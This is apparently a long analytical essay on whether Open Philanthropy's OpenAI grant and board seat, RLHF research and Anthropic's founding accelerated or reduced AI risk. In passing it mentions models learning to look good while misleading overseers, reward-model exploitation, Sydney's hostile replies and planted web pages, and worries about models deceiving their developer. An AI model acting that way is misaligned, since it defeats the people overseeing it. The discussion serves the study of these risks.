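John Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, reconstructed the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017. After Musk left in February 2018, he was one of four, alongside three co-founders of the company, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. His share of the votes was never that large again. Reid Hoffman joined in March and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, in April, and by the end of 2020 Karnofsky was one of eight.

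During Karnofsky's term as a director, OpenAI wrote its Charter, held back GPT-2, created its for-profit arm and took Microsoft's money. Nobody has publicly connected any of these decisions to him. The most important question of his first year was whether Musk should control the for-profit company. OPB reports that Altman testified the co-founders thought no single person should control AGI. Refusing Musk control was a good decision by Open Philanthropy's standards, but Altman's explanation credits the founders. The reply attributed to Moskovitz says only that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to think about them. It adds that it is hard to establish what difference any director makes. This is true, but it leaves the funder's side without a concrete example of success.

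The value of the board seat was tested near the end of Karnofsky's term. Simon Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a press report that Dario Amodei and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, failed, and left to found Anthropic. The report relies on three people familiar with the attempt. Karnofsky was a director and Amodei's brother-in-law, so he had more reason than most to listen but also a reason to stay out of it. His part in the episode, if any, is not public.

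Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Open Philanthropy lost the first holder of its board seat because of a family tie it had disclosed in 2017, though nobody could have predicted then that Amodei would co-found a rival to OpenAI.

Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was by then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded. Loeber treats the seat as permanent and infers that Karnofsky chose her as his successor. A reader of Loeber's timeline replied that the agreement had lasted only three years, and Karnofsky later described it as covering "a few years". If the reader is right, Karnofsky could recommend Toner but not insist on her, and she had no right to pass the seat on.

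So by the time the seat might have mattered most, it depended on the goodwill of the other directors. Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd all left in the first seven months of 2023, and the board could not agree on replacements. That November, Toner was one of the four directors who removed Altman. If her seat had been empty, the other three would still have outnumbered Altman and Brockman, but if an ally of Altman's had held it, the board would have split three to three. The grant may therefore have made the removal possible, through a chain of events that nobody planned in 2017. Toner left the board after Altman came back, and nobody with a similar link to Open Philanthropy replaced her.

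Even while it lasted, the board seat gave its holder less information than Open Philanthropy had probably hoped. In an interview quoted in *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, Toner said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that for years he had made their job difficult by withholding information and sometimes lying. Toner had lost a fight with Altman, so her account may be one-sided. But if the board did learn of OpenAI's most important product from Twitter, a director worried about acceleration had no chance to object before its release.

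Shlegeris thinks it is too easy to call the board seat ineffective in hindsight. When the board fired Altman, prediction markets gave him a real chance of staying fired, and if he had, the same critics might now be praising the grant. The critic Shlegeris was answering replied that Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI far better than the average bettor did and should have seen how weak the board was. But what Open Philanthropy knew about OpenAI in 2023 is weak evidence of what it could have foreseen in 2017, when OpenAI was a charity without investors and its employees had no Microsoft offer to leave for.

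### Recruits and reputation

The grant also signaled to people who trusted Open Philanthropy that OpenAI was a reasonable place to work. Hoffman warned in his essay, published a few weeks later, that OpenAI would draw talented people away from long-term safety research. Other critics say the grant made OpenAI look more public-spirited than it was, because OpenAI could point to a director from a foundation that cared about preventing catastrophe.

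Ryan Greenblatt, who has called the 2017 grant quite likely Open Philanthropy's best, agrees that its effect on recruitment could matter more than the money. In 2023 he guessed that people with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. He thought the grant was not responsible for most of them being there, and that their presence was probably good on balance because it brought safety work and influence.

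If the grant accounted for even a twentieth of that acceleration, it moved AI forward by between nine days and eight weeks. The upper end is well above the three days in the table. The same recruits would also count toward *b*, since some of them did the alignment research that Greenblatt values. It is very hard to say how much of either effect the grant caused. Amodei and Christiano were at OpenAI or on their way there before Open Philanthropy gave it anything, and OpenAI did not need a foundation's approval to attract machine learning researchers, because it was famous and offered high salaries and interesting problems. But Open Philanthropy's approval may have mattered a lot to people deciding whether such work was ethical.

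### Karnofsky's defence

Some months before the board crisis, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Karnofsky accepted that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he said OpenAI had set important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would otherwise have been doing similar work. He called the claim that OpenAI was a negative force "highly debatable".

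He then judged the grant separately from OpenAI, since much of its purpose was to take part in the company's early decisions. He disagreed that the grant was net negative, though he added, "but I don't know". By then he was married to Anthropic's president, and he has said that through her he had a financial interest in both companies. That is a reason to treat his view of OpenAI with caution, although a stake in its rival could have biased him in either direction.

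The distinction between the grant and the company is sound. OpenAI would have existed without the grant, so the grant could have been good on balance even if founding OpenAI was a disaster. Critics have to show that the grant made OpenAI worse, or made it move faster, than it would have otherwise.

Greenblatt offered a similar defence with numbers. He thought it would be an "amazingly good trade" if the grant sped up the race by 0.001% (about 53 minutes over ten years) and made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though he expected the real speed-up to be far larger. His opponent said that a speed-up of 0.1%, or less than four days over the same period, might already do more harm than the extra focus did good, but was uncertain enough that a decent counterargument could reverse this opinion. The size of the speed-up was the easier part of their disagreement, because they had no way to say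 how much a company's focus on alignment reduces the risk when it keeps building more capable models.

One supposed benefit of the grant was OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on alignment over the next four years. A supporter of the grant thought this promise alone justified it. Another commenter noted that the computing power used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than a thousandth of the 2027 amount. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. No public evidence links the promise to Open Philanthropy's board seat.

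Other critics accept the theory of influence but think Open Philanthropy carried it out badly. They ask why it did so little to keep a board seat it had paid $30 million to get. They also cite OpenAI's exit agreements, which barred departing staff from criticising the company. When somebody raised the subject with Karnofsky in 2022, after he had left the board, he answered that he didn't know whether OpenAI used such agreements and hadn't signed one himself. He could have asked his contacts there, or Toner. Ideally, a director placed on the board to oversee governance would have learned about the agreements while serving, since they kept former employees from warning anyone about other problems.

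One critic estimated that the $30 million could have funded an organisation the size of MIRI for about ten years at its 2017 budget, or about four at its 2020 budget. A grant can reduce risk and still be a poor choice if another grant would have reduced it much more. That would be a serious mistake, but it counts as a sign error only if we compare the grant with spending the money on other safety work, rather than with leaving it unspent. Open Philanthropy had more money in 2017 than it knew how to spend well on AI risk, so leaving it unspent is the more realistic comparison for that year.

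Judging by the public evidence, the grant money probably had a small effect on the timing of AI, and the board seat had no demonstrated effect on OpenAI's safety before 2023. The recruits might have mattered more than either. These results fall well short of what Open Philanthropy hoped for, as an honest reviewer in 2020 would probably have had to admit, but they don't establish a sign error.

### Christiano joins OpenAI's board in 2026

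Paul Christiano, one of the two friends named in the 2017 disclosure, has since made a similar bet with his own career. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and then worked on testing advanced models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he joined the nonprofit board and its safety committee in September 2026 and is also a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

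Christiano thought the danger was close when he joined OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that OpenAI expects it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, while his own forecast runs from several months to several years. He estimates the risk at 4% within one year and 15% within three, so most of the three-year risk falls in the second and third years. He writes that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it "rises to the occasion".

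The appointment rests on the same theory as the 2017 grant, but without the money. Suppose OpenAI accounts for a third of Christiano's 15%, and his work on the committee removes a hundredth of that third. The gain is 0.05 percentage points, the same as from a month's delay in the table's lower column for *r*. He would not have to accomplish much for the appointment to be worthwhile, provided it doesn't also speed up OpenAI or make its critics quieter.

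Christiano's formal position is stronger than Karnofsky's in one respect. Karnofsky had a vote on a board with general authority over the company, while Christiano sits on a committee with a specific power, set out in OpenAI's agreement with California, to require safety measures and to halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Open Philanthropy had no regulator to back it up in 2017, but OpenAI's nonprofit must now warn California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's power. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have the right to meet the nonprofit board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, according to 80,000 Hours.

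But Christiano mainly fears AI that speeds up AI research, and a company can use such a system internally long before releasing it. The committee has power over releases, but it is much less clear whether its authority to require safety measures can slow that internal work. OpenAI also has investors now, unlike when Karnofsky joined, and they could lose a great deal from a delay.

Christiano also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". But few people who read about his appointment will also read this disclaimer, and the OpenAI Foundation presented his arrival as strengthening its oversight and called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

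The appointment also deprives the government of much of the help of one of the few people with long experience of both alignment research and testing. Christiano remains a senior adviser at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he has to recuse himself there from everything involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. The government's loss has to be weighed against any good he does at OpenAI.

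Richard Ngo resigned in protest from Constellation, a centre in Berkeley where many safety researchers work. He argued that the most important lesson of the past decade is how AI companies captured the safety movement, and that resisting this begins with speaking plainly about them. In his view, Christiano had in effect committed not to. Ngo's worry about honesty applies to any director, but there was a further reason for it in Christiano's case, because he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement in 2021 and had not said so publicly until readers asked him after the appointment. He then gave a detailed account, which the person who had pressed him hardest found reasonable, and said he had no shares in OpenAI.

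Other researchers defended a division of labour in which some people speak less freely in public so that they can argue inside powerful institutions, while others stay independent and say what they think. That can work if the people inside change decisions and enough well-informed people remain outside. Christiano's statement also counts somewhat against Ngo's prediction, because few directors announce on joining that their company is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But it will be harder for him to say later that a particular decision by OpenAI was reckless when he has heard the reasons for it in confidence and may have voted on it.

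## Learning from human feedback and the arrival of ChatGPT

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a step towards the harder problem of judging the work of AI systems too capable for people to check unaided. He expected people to face this problem one day, and he had ideas about how AI assistants could help. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training an AI on human judgements was impractical because human time is expensive. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) explains that he set out to show that the simple version worked, so that people would take an interest in fixing its deeper flaws.

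Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked well enough to become part of ChatGPT. Critics now argue that it helped turn language models into a mass product, and that this outweighed any benefit to safety.

### What RLHF adds to a language model

A raw language model predicts how text will continue. If someone types a request, the most likely continuation may not be an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories. Asked what a list in some computer code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one.

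The OpenAI team used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, in three steps.

About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, called *supervised fine-tuning*, used about 13,000 prompts. A company that stopped here would already have a more useful model.

**Comparisons.** The model then wrote between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives any answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will prefer:

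**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)))**

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make this quantity as small as possible:

**loss = −average of log P(the answer the contractor preferred)**

When the reward model gives an 88% chance to the answer the contractor preferred, the loss on that pair is 0.13. When it gives 88% to the other answer, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes change the scores the most.

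**Reinforcement learning.** In the last step the language model answers about 31,000 prompts with no person involved. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It tries to maximise

**average of [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ) ]**

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model now gives answer *y*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that it gave that answer after the first step. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from that earlier version. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as likely as before. The penalty is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46 points, so the answer has to score at least that much better to be worth the change. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only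 an approximation. A language model trained to maximize the reward model's score without limit would learn to give odd answers that the reward model overrates and people dislike.

InstructGPT's objective has one more term, γ × average of log π(*x*), which rewards the model for predicting text from its original training data. The team added it because the model had become worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. They called this decline an "alignment tax" and worried that a large one would tempt companies to use less aligned models. The extra term removed most of the decline.

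The model learns whatever its raters reward, including their mistakes. OpenAI had told its contractors to favour answers that admitted uncertainty. When the team asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. The team suspected that the instruction to reward humility was partly responsible.

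RLHF also required little computing. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, the two rounds of training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, so any company that could afford to train a large language model could also afford RLHF.

### From Atari games to a free chatbot

Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the first paper in this line of work in 2017. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by having people watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one. Christiano had considered using a program to generate the feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

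Christiano wanted to move on to language at once. A prototype he built with Alec Radford in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, was more convinced that language was the right place to study alignment, and in 2018 he started a larger team. It finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and a second paper, on summarising text, brought the method close to ready for products. Ryan Lowe eventually led the effort to use the method in products, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano had left OpenAI by then.

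ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. John Schulman, who had pioneered PPO, was working on WebGPT by 2021. Richard Ngo joined OpenAI that year, and in *What just happened?* he remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project, with roughly the reasoning that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. In a comment on Ngo's history, one of Schulman's colleagues on the reinforcement learning team says he told everyone involved at the time that this was "obviously not a good theory of impact".

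According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, as well as ideas from InstructGPT. A member of the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". OpenAI kept the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback but dropped the browsing, which was unreliable.

Irving's team at DeepMind reached much the same point separately with Sparrow, which it described in 2022. Demis Hassabis had doubted that the method would work because it "seemed too easy". He later said that the raw networks were not very compelling to talk to and that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". His account is useful evidence because he has tried to build a chatbot with and without the method, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of something his main rival had made famous.

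OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. By February 2023, Reuters had reported an analyst's estimate that it was the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, Google hurried to respond, and investors put many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo calls the launch one of the events that have most accelerated the field.

### The GPT-3 that the small model beat

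The best-known evidence for the power of RLHF comes from the InstructGPT paper, in which raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Ngo uses this result against Christiano, who has written that ChatGPT's effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. When Ngo quotes the result, he adds in brackets that the losing GPT-3 was "trained with supervised fine-tuning". If so, reinforcement learning would have made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size, even against a model that had already learned from demonstrations, and Christiano's claim would be very hard to defend.

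But the bracketed words are wrong. Ngo took them from a chart of how often raters preferred each model's answers to those of the supervised 175-billion-parameter model. The model that lost to the small InstructGPT was plain GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues write that the only difference between the two is InstructGPT's further training on human data. Plain GPT-3 lost even when the team put worked examples into its prompt. The result is therefore strong evidence that some training on human data beats none, which Christiano never denied.

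The paper also includes the comparison that Ngo needs. At the full size of 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73% of the time. That advantage is solid but much less dramatic. It also overstates the method's own contribution, because InstructGPT had learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts on top of the demonstrations. If OpenAI had paid its contractors to write more demonstrations instead, the supervised model would probably have been better too.

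Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, has raised a different objection. The contractors who judged the models had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT may have learned their particular tastes. The team tested for this by hiring new contractors who had produced no training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. The team also divided its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by people they had learned from and 70% of those made by the group left out, so they had not just memorised the tastes of a few individuals. But the new contractors came from the same agencies, and neither test would detect a preference that most such workers share, perhaps for confident or tidy answers.

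Another experiment, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), used a task with a checkable answer. Models were given written feedback and had to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the largest InstructGPT and 38.5% for the largest GPT-3. These were the versions OpenAI offered to customers, which may differ a little from those in its paper, but that would hardly explain a gap of 36 percentage points between the small model and GPT-3. Raters liked the small model because it tried to do what they asked, but it was far less capable than a model 100 times its size, and RLHF had not made the large model more capable.

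### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF

Christiano gives three other reasons why ChatGPT took off. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to the public, whereas earlier models were for developers. It was also much easier to access. And hardly anyone outside the field had noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3, so people were astonished when they tried one. He thinks the public would have caught up soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out three and a half months later.

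The timing partly supports him. OpenAI had been offering developers models that follow instructions for most of 2022, and nothing like the ChatGPT boom followed.

Both sides also cite two models that OpenAI sold before launching ChatGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and Christiano had seen direct comparisons suggesting that its advantage was real but modest. Others who used the models disagreed. One had gotten poor results from the older model in small-scale Turing tests, and thought ChatGPT was plainly better at conversation on the day it came out. The newer model appeared only a few days before ChatGPT, so the public had no time to respond to it, and it may have differed from the older one in other ways.

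A further problem with using these two models to play down RLHF is that the older one also learned from human feedback. OpenAI had people rate the model's answers and then trained it to imitate the highest-rated ones, which some researchers count as a form of RLHF. The comparison therefore tests whether the reinforcement learning step is worthwhile, but not how a chatbot would have done without any ratings.

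Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious in early 2023 for hostile and erratic replies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that Sydney showed the next best alternative to RLHF gives a company a product it can't sell. He relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Other commenters pointed out that Sydney kept repeating itself, a fault that earlier models without full RLHF didn't have, so even if the guess is right, Microsoft may just have trained it badly. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find.

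Branwen's more general point holds despite these objections. A model's average performance on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how it behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave, and a large company cares a great deal about the latter. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, which would reconcile much of the evidence. People probably came mostly for the interface and the price, since a somewhat weaker model had been available for months without attracting them. But a company can offer a free chatbot to everybody only if the chatbot rarely embarrasses it, and RLHF probably helped OpenAI release one when it did.

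### Days, weeks and ten billion dollars

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than the figures often quoted from them suggest. Christiano said that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and Habryka said that it was worth $10 billion of investment. These figures measure different things, and the two men's views moved much closer as they argued.

The "few days" comes from a footnote that Christiano added long after publishing his retrospective. In it he makes what he calls a wild guess about the effect of his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on both RLHF and early language models. He thought he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which is consistent with his "few days". He made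 the guess knowing what ChatGPT had done, but it covers only his own contribution.

Habryka argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to $10 billion of extra spending on AI capabilities. He credited at least half of this effect to RLHF, which he called the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. As Christiano replied, that claim was too strong because OpenAI had also improved the underlying model considerably in between.

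When Christiano challenged the figure, Habryka showed how he would get to it:

- Total investment in AI in 2023 is between $200 billion and $500 billion.
- It could easily have been 50% higher or lower, and about half of that variation depends on which products take off. This leaves $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain.
- ChatGPT accounts for somewhere between 8% and 20% of that, or $10 billion.

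Nobody in the discussion had measured any of these inputs. A commenter objected that with $50 billion each, the four largest technology companies could each pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, which is implausibly many to add to AI work so quickly. The commenter instead guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. With that total and Habryka's other proportions, the estimate of ChatGPT's effect falls to between $1 billion and $2.5 billion.

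Christiano had assumed that Habryka was using a narrower definition of investment. Once he saw the total, he was "probably happy to agree" that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2–5%. But he still wanted to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, rather than count the money as if it would never have come otherwise. If the public would have taken notice of AI at GPT-4's release anyway, ChatGPT brought the $10 billion forward by three and a half months, which matters much less than an extra $10 billion.

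Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka assumed that each new dollar would speed up AI three to five times as much as the average dollar, because more of the new money would go directly towards general intelligence. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

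The table applies the formula from the start, *r* × *m* − *b*, to these guesses. It uses the same low and high values of *r* (the risk that each lost month adds) as for the Open Philanthropy grant. The last two columns give the safety gains that would offset the acceleration.

| Estimate | Acceleration (*m*) | Gain needed at *r* = 0.05 | Gain needed at *r* = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work in 2017–2020 | about 4 days | 0.007 points | 0.07 points |
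| Christiano, for ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 0.01–0.05 points | 0.13–0.52 points |
| Habryka, for ChatGPT's release | 8–16 weeks | 0.09–0.18 points | 1.0–2.1 points |

Only part of each figure in the last two rows is attributable to RLHF. If that part is half, as Habryka says, his figure for RLHF is four to eight weeks. The two men's disagreement about ChatGPT changes the answer by a factor of two to sixteen, depending on which ends of their ranges are right, while the choice of *r*, which they barely discussed, changes it by a factor of eleven.

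Habryka also worried less about the weeks than about the number of companies now in the race. He thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the independent laboratories, and that governments would find it harder to regulate AI once both had committed to it. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors. If Habryka is right, the harm from a more crowded race counts against the safety gains.

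### What people expected before ChatGPT

Whether developing RLHF was an error of judgement depends on what people could have foreseen. Habryka says he argued for two years before ChatGPT that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembers it, Christiano and others replied that if RLHF were so commercially valuable, people who cared only about capabilities would already be working on it. Meanwhile, he says, they defended their own work by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them.

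These two views are hard to hold together, because if nobody else was going to do the work, the people who did it are also responsible for its commercial effects. Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF wouldn't happen. He thought somebody would do it once it mattered for business, and that doing it earlier would let researchers start sooner on the next problem. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering, and neither man produced the old exchanges.

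It is unclear whether people without a safety motive would soon have done the same work. Habryka said that by the time of ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. He overlooked Sparrow, but Irving, who led that work, had started OpenAI's language team, so Sparrow is weak evidence that people without a safety motive would soon have developed RLHF. Christiano's better example is Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who, Christiano thinks, wanted to make useful things. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully for it.

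If Christiano is right that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, then RLHF did little to speed up ChatGPT, but it also did little to make ChatGPT better behaved. This weakens his side's argument, because the safety gains would have to come almost entirely from what RLHF let researchers do next.

### A base for harder methods

That was always the main hope. RLHF fails when people can't tell good work from bad, which could happen if an AI wrote a million lines of code. Researchers had proposed several remedies by 2018. In *debate*, which Irving favoured, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. In Leike's *recursive reward modelling*, AI assistants help people evaluate a more capable system's output. Christiano's *iterated amplification* breaks a hard question into parts that assistants can handle. All three need a way to train a model on expensive human judgements,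 and RLHF provides one.

Christiano also argued that researchers can learn things from a working system that they can't learn from theory. They could predict that RLHF would break down, but they learned more by building it and watching how it failed. It's also hard to persuade anyone to work on a speculative flaw in a method that nobody has implemented. Critics worry that RLHF hides problems, since a model can learn to look good without being good. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that they need to study models that have learned to mislead their overseers.

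In a comment on *What just happened?*, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing capable AI, defended working on human feedback before debate. He argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debating helped or the model had only benefited from the human ratings.

The summarisation paper gives some support to this defence. The team deliberately pushed its model towards ever higher scores from the reward model and measured when the summaries began to get worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rarely praises work from AI companies, was pleased that they had foreseen this failure and measured it, which he called unprecedented at the time. When a commenter told Ngo, who had made the charge, that Yudkowsky had liked the research, Ngo said it moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only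 looks bad in hindsight.

The harder methods have been disappointing so far. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the "next thing" never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research of this kind at OpenAI, and neither got very far. Christiano's explanation is probably the most damaging evidence against starting early. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models of about 7 billion parameters, but he was off by a factor of about 100, and most of the follow-up work didn't do well on GPT-3. He said the most compelling argument against the value of his work was that researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suit small models.

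### Three ways today's models could have been worse

Marks accepts that alignment research has made AI more profitable and so sped it up. But he thinks critics treat the present state of AI safety as if it were as bad as it could be, and in 2026 he listed three ways in which it might have been worse:

- Models as capable as today's could do a great deal of damage, and mostly don't because they refrain from it, with some help from outside safeguards.
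- Models might not have produced a running text in ordinary language that roughly narrates their thinking and that people can monitor.
- Models might have been nearly useless at tasks without a checkable answer. They could have been brilliant at making money and no help in investigating how another AI behaves.

This is a fair reminder that things could have gone differently, but it's weak evidence for RLHF in particular. Marks himself writes that all three are probably due largely to building AI out of language models. A model trained on human writing already reasons in human language and has learned how decent people behave. He adds that many believe training mainly selects one of the characters such a model can already play. RLHF may have helped select a good one, but training the model to imitate good examples might have done the same. Ngo replied to Marks that most of what has gone better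 than expected was luck.

The first item on the list also depends on an unrealistic comparison between today's models and the same models without the training that makes them behave. One commenter replied that companies couldn't have released models without that training at nearly the same rate, because they would have faced lawsuits and regulators. If that's right, without alignment work we would have had weaker models, and they would have arrived later. Sydney is a small example, because its bad behaviour made people doubt whether Microsoft had a product at all.

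RLHF also makes models obedient, which helps only when the person giving instructions means well. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but much more when told to be toxic. They called its willingness to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. OpenAI and others later used RLHF to teach models to refuse such instructions. This can partly fix the problem, but it adds a second set of preferences for raters to enforce.

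### Less human feedback

RLHF soon became standard. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* said that all the labs were using it and its variants to align models such as ChatGPT. Companies have since replaced much of the human feedback. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced many of the human ratings with feedback from a model that judged answers against written principles. Christiano says that he and his colleagues had discussed this possibility at OpenAI, expecting that models might one day predict human judgements well enough to make new ratings unnecessary.

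Companies now also do a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer and no reward model is needed. This has made models far more capable, but it doesn't teach them what people want when an answer is a matter of judgement. Companies still depend on descendants of RLHF for that.

Ngo fears that Anthropic now uses AI help so widely that it can't reliably tell whether its own models are deceiving it. He also expects the next dispute of this kind to be about methods for grading work that nobody can easily check, which Marks's team studies. Better grading would let people supervise systems that know more than they do. It would also let companies train those systems on many valuable tasks that they can't train them on now. Ngo predicts that the methods will be good enough for this training long before they are good enough to oversee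 a much more capable AI.

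## The founding of Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI and worked out the scaling laws that helped to justify it. They left after some of them had unsuccessfully asked OpenAI's board to push out Sam Altman. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic who has helped run the research programme AI Safety Camp, reports that Dario Amodei was also aggrieved that OpenAI had quickly turned GPT-3 into a commercial product with Microsoft. Amodei had not intended this and apparently felt that Altman had misled him.

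Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the founders' main argument for starting another AI company. They thought safety researchers had to work on "frontier" systems, the most capable of the day, and that this required an organisation that could handle large models and also put safety first. They admitted to "a difficult trade-off". Their research might speed up a dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with outdated models.

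Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls the other half of the theory a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that they have to match its good practices to compete for staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

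Amodei claims that a company run this way can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. That is a claim about the sign of founding Anthropic, measured against the right counterfactual. It depends on four narrower claims:

- Safety researchers need models close to the most capable ones.
- They can't get good enough access to such models unless their own company builds them.
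- Their company can stay near the frontier without speeding it up much.
- Other companies will copy its safety practices.

### Research on the most capable models

There is good evidence that some safety research needs large models. Anthropic gave debate as an example of a method that researchers can't test on small models. Paul Christiano underestimated how large the models would need to be, which supports this. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong.

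But Amodei has also weakened the case for starting so early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the models Anthropic trained in its first two years were also too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers that worried the founders most. The founders could still answer that they needed a team, computers and paying customers in place by the time the models became worth studying.

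Critics disagree about how much the early research achieved. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo praises a paper on how well language models know what they know, and Chris Olah's interpretability team, which tries to work out what a network computes internally. He is much more critical of Anthropic's first paper, which described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. He argues that the team was inventing language agents so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing kind of agent safer.

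Ellen thinks even interpretability has stalled, because researchers can explain small parts of a network only under artificially narrow conditions. Much of the early work that Ngo admires used deliberately tiny networks that a university could have trained. The research critics respect most was therefore among the least dependent on a frontier company.

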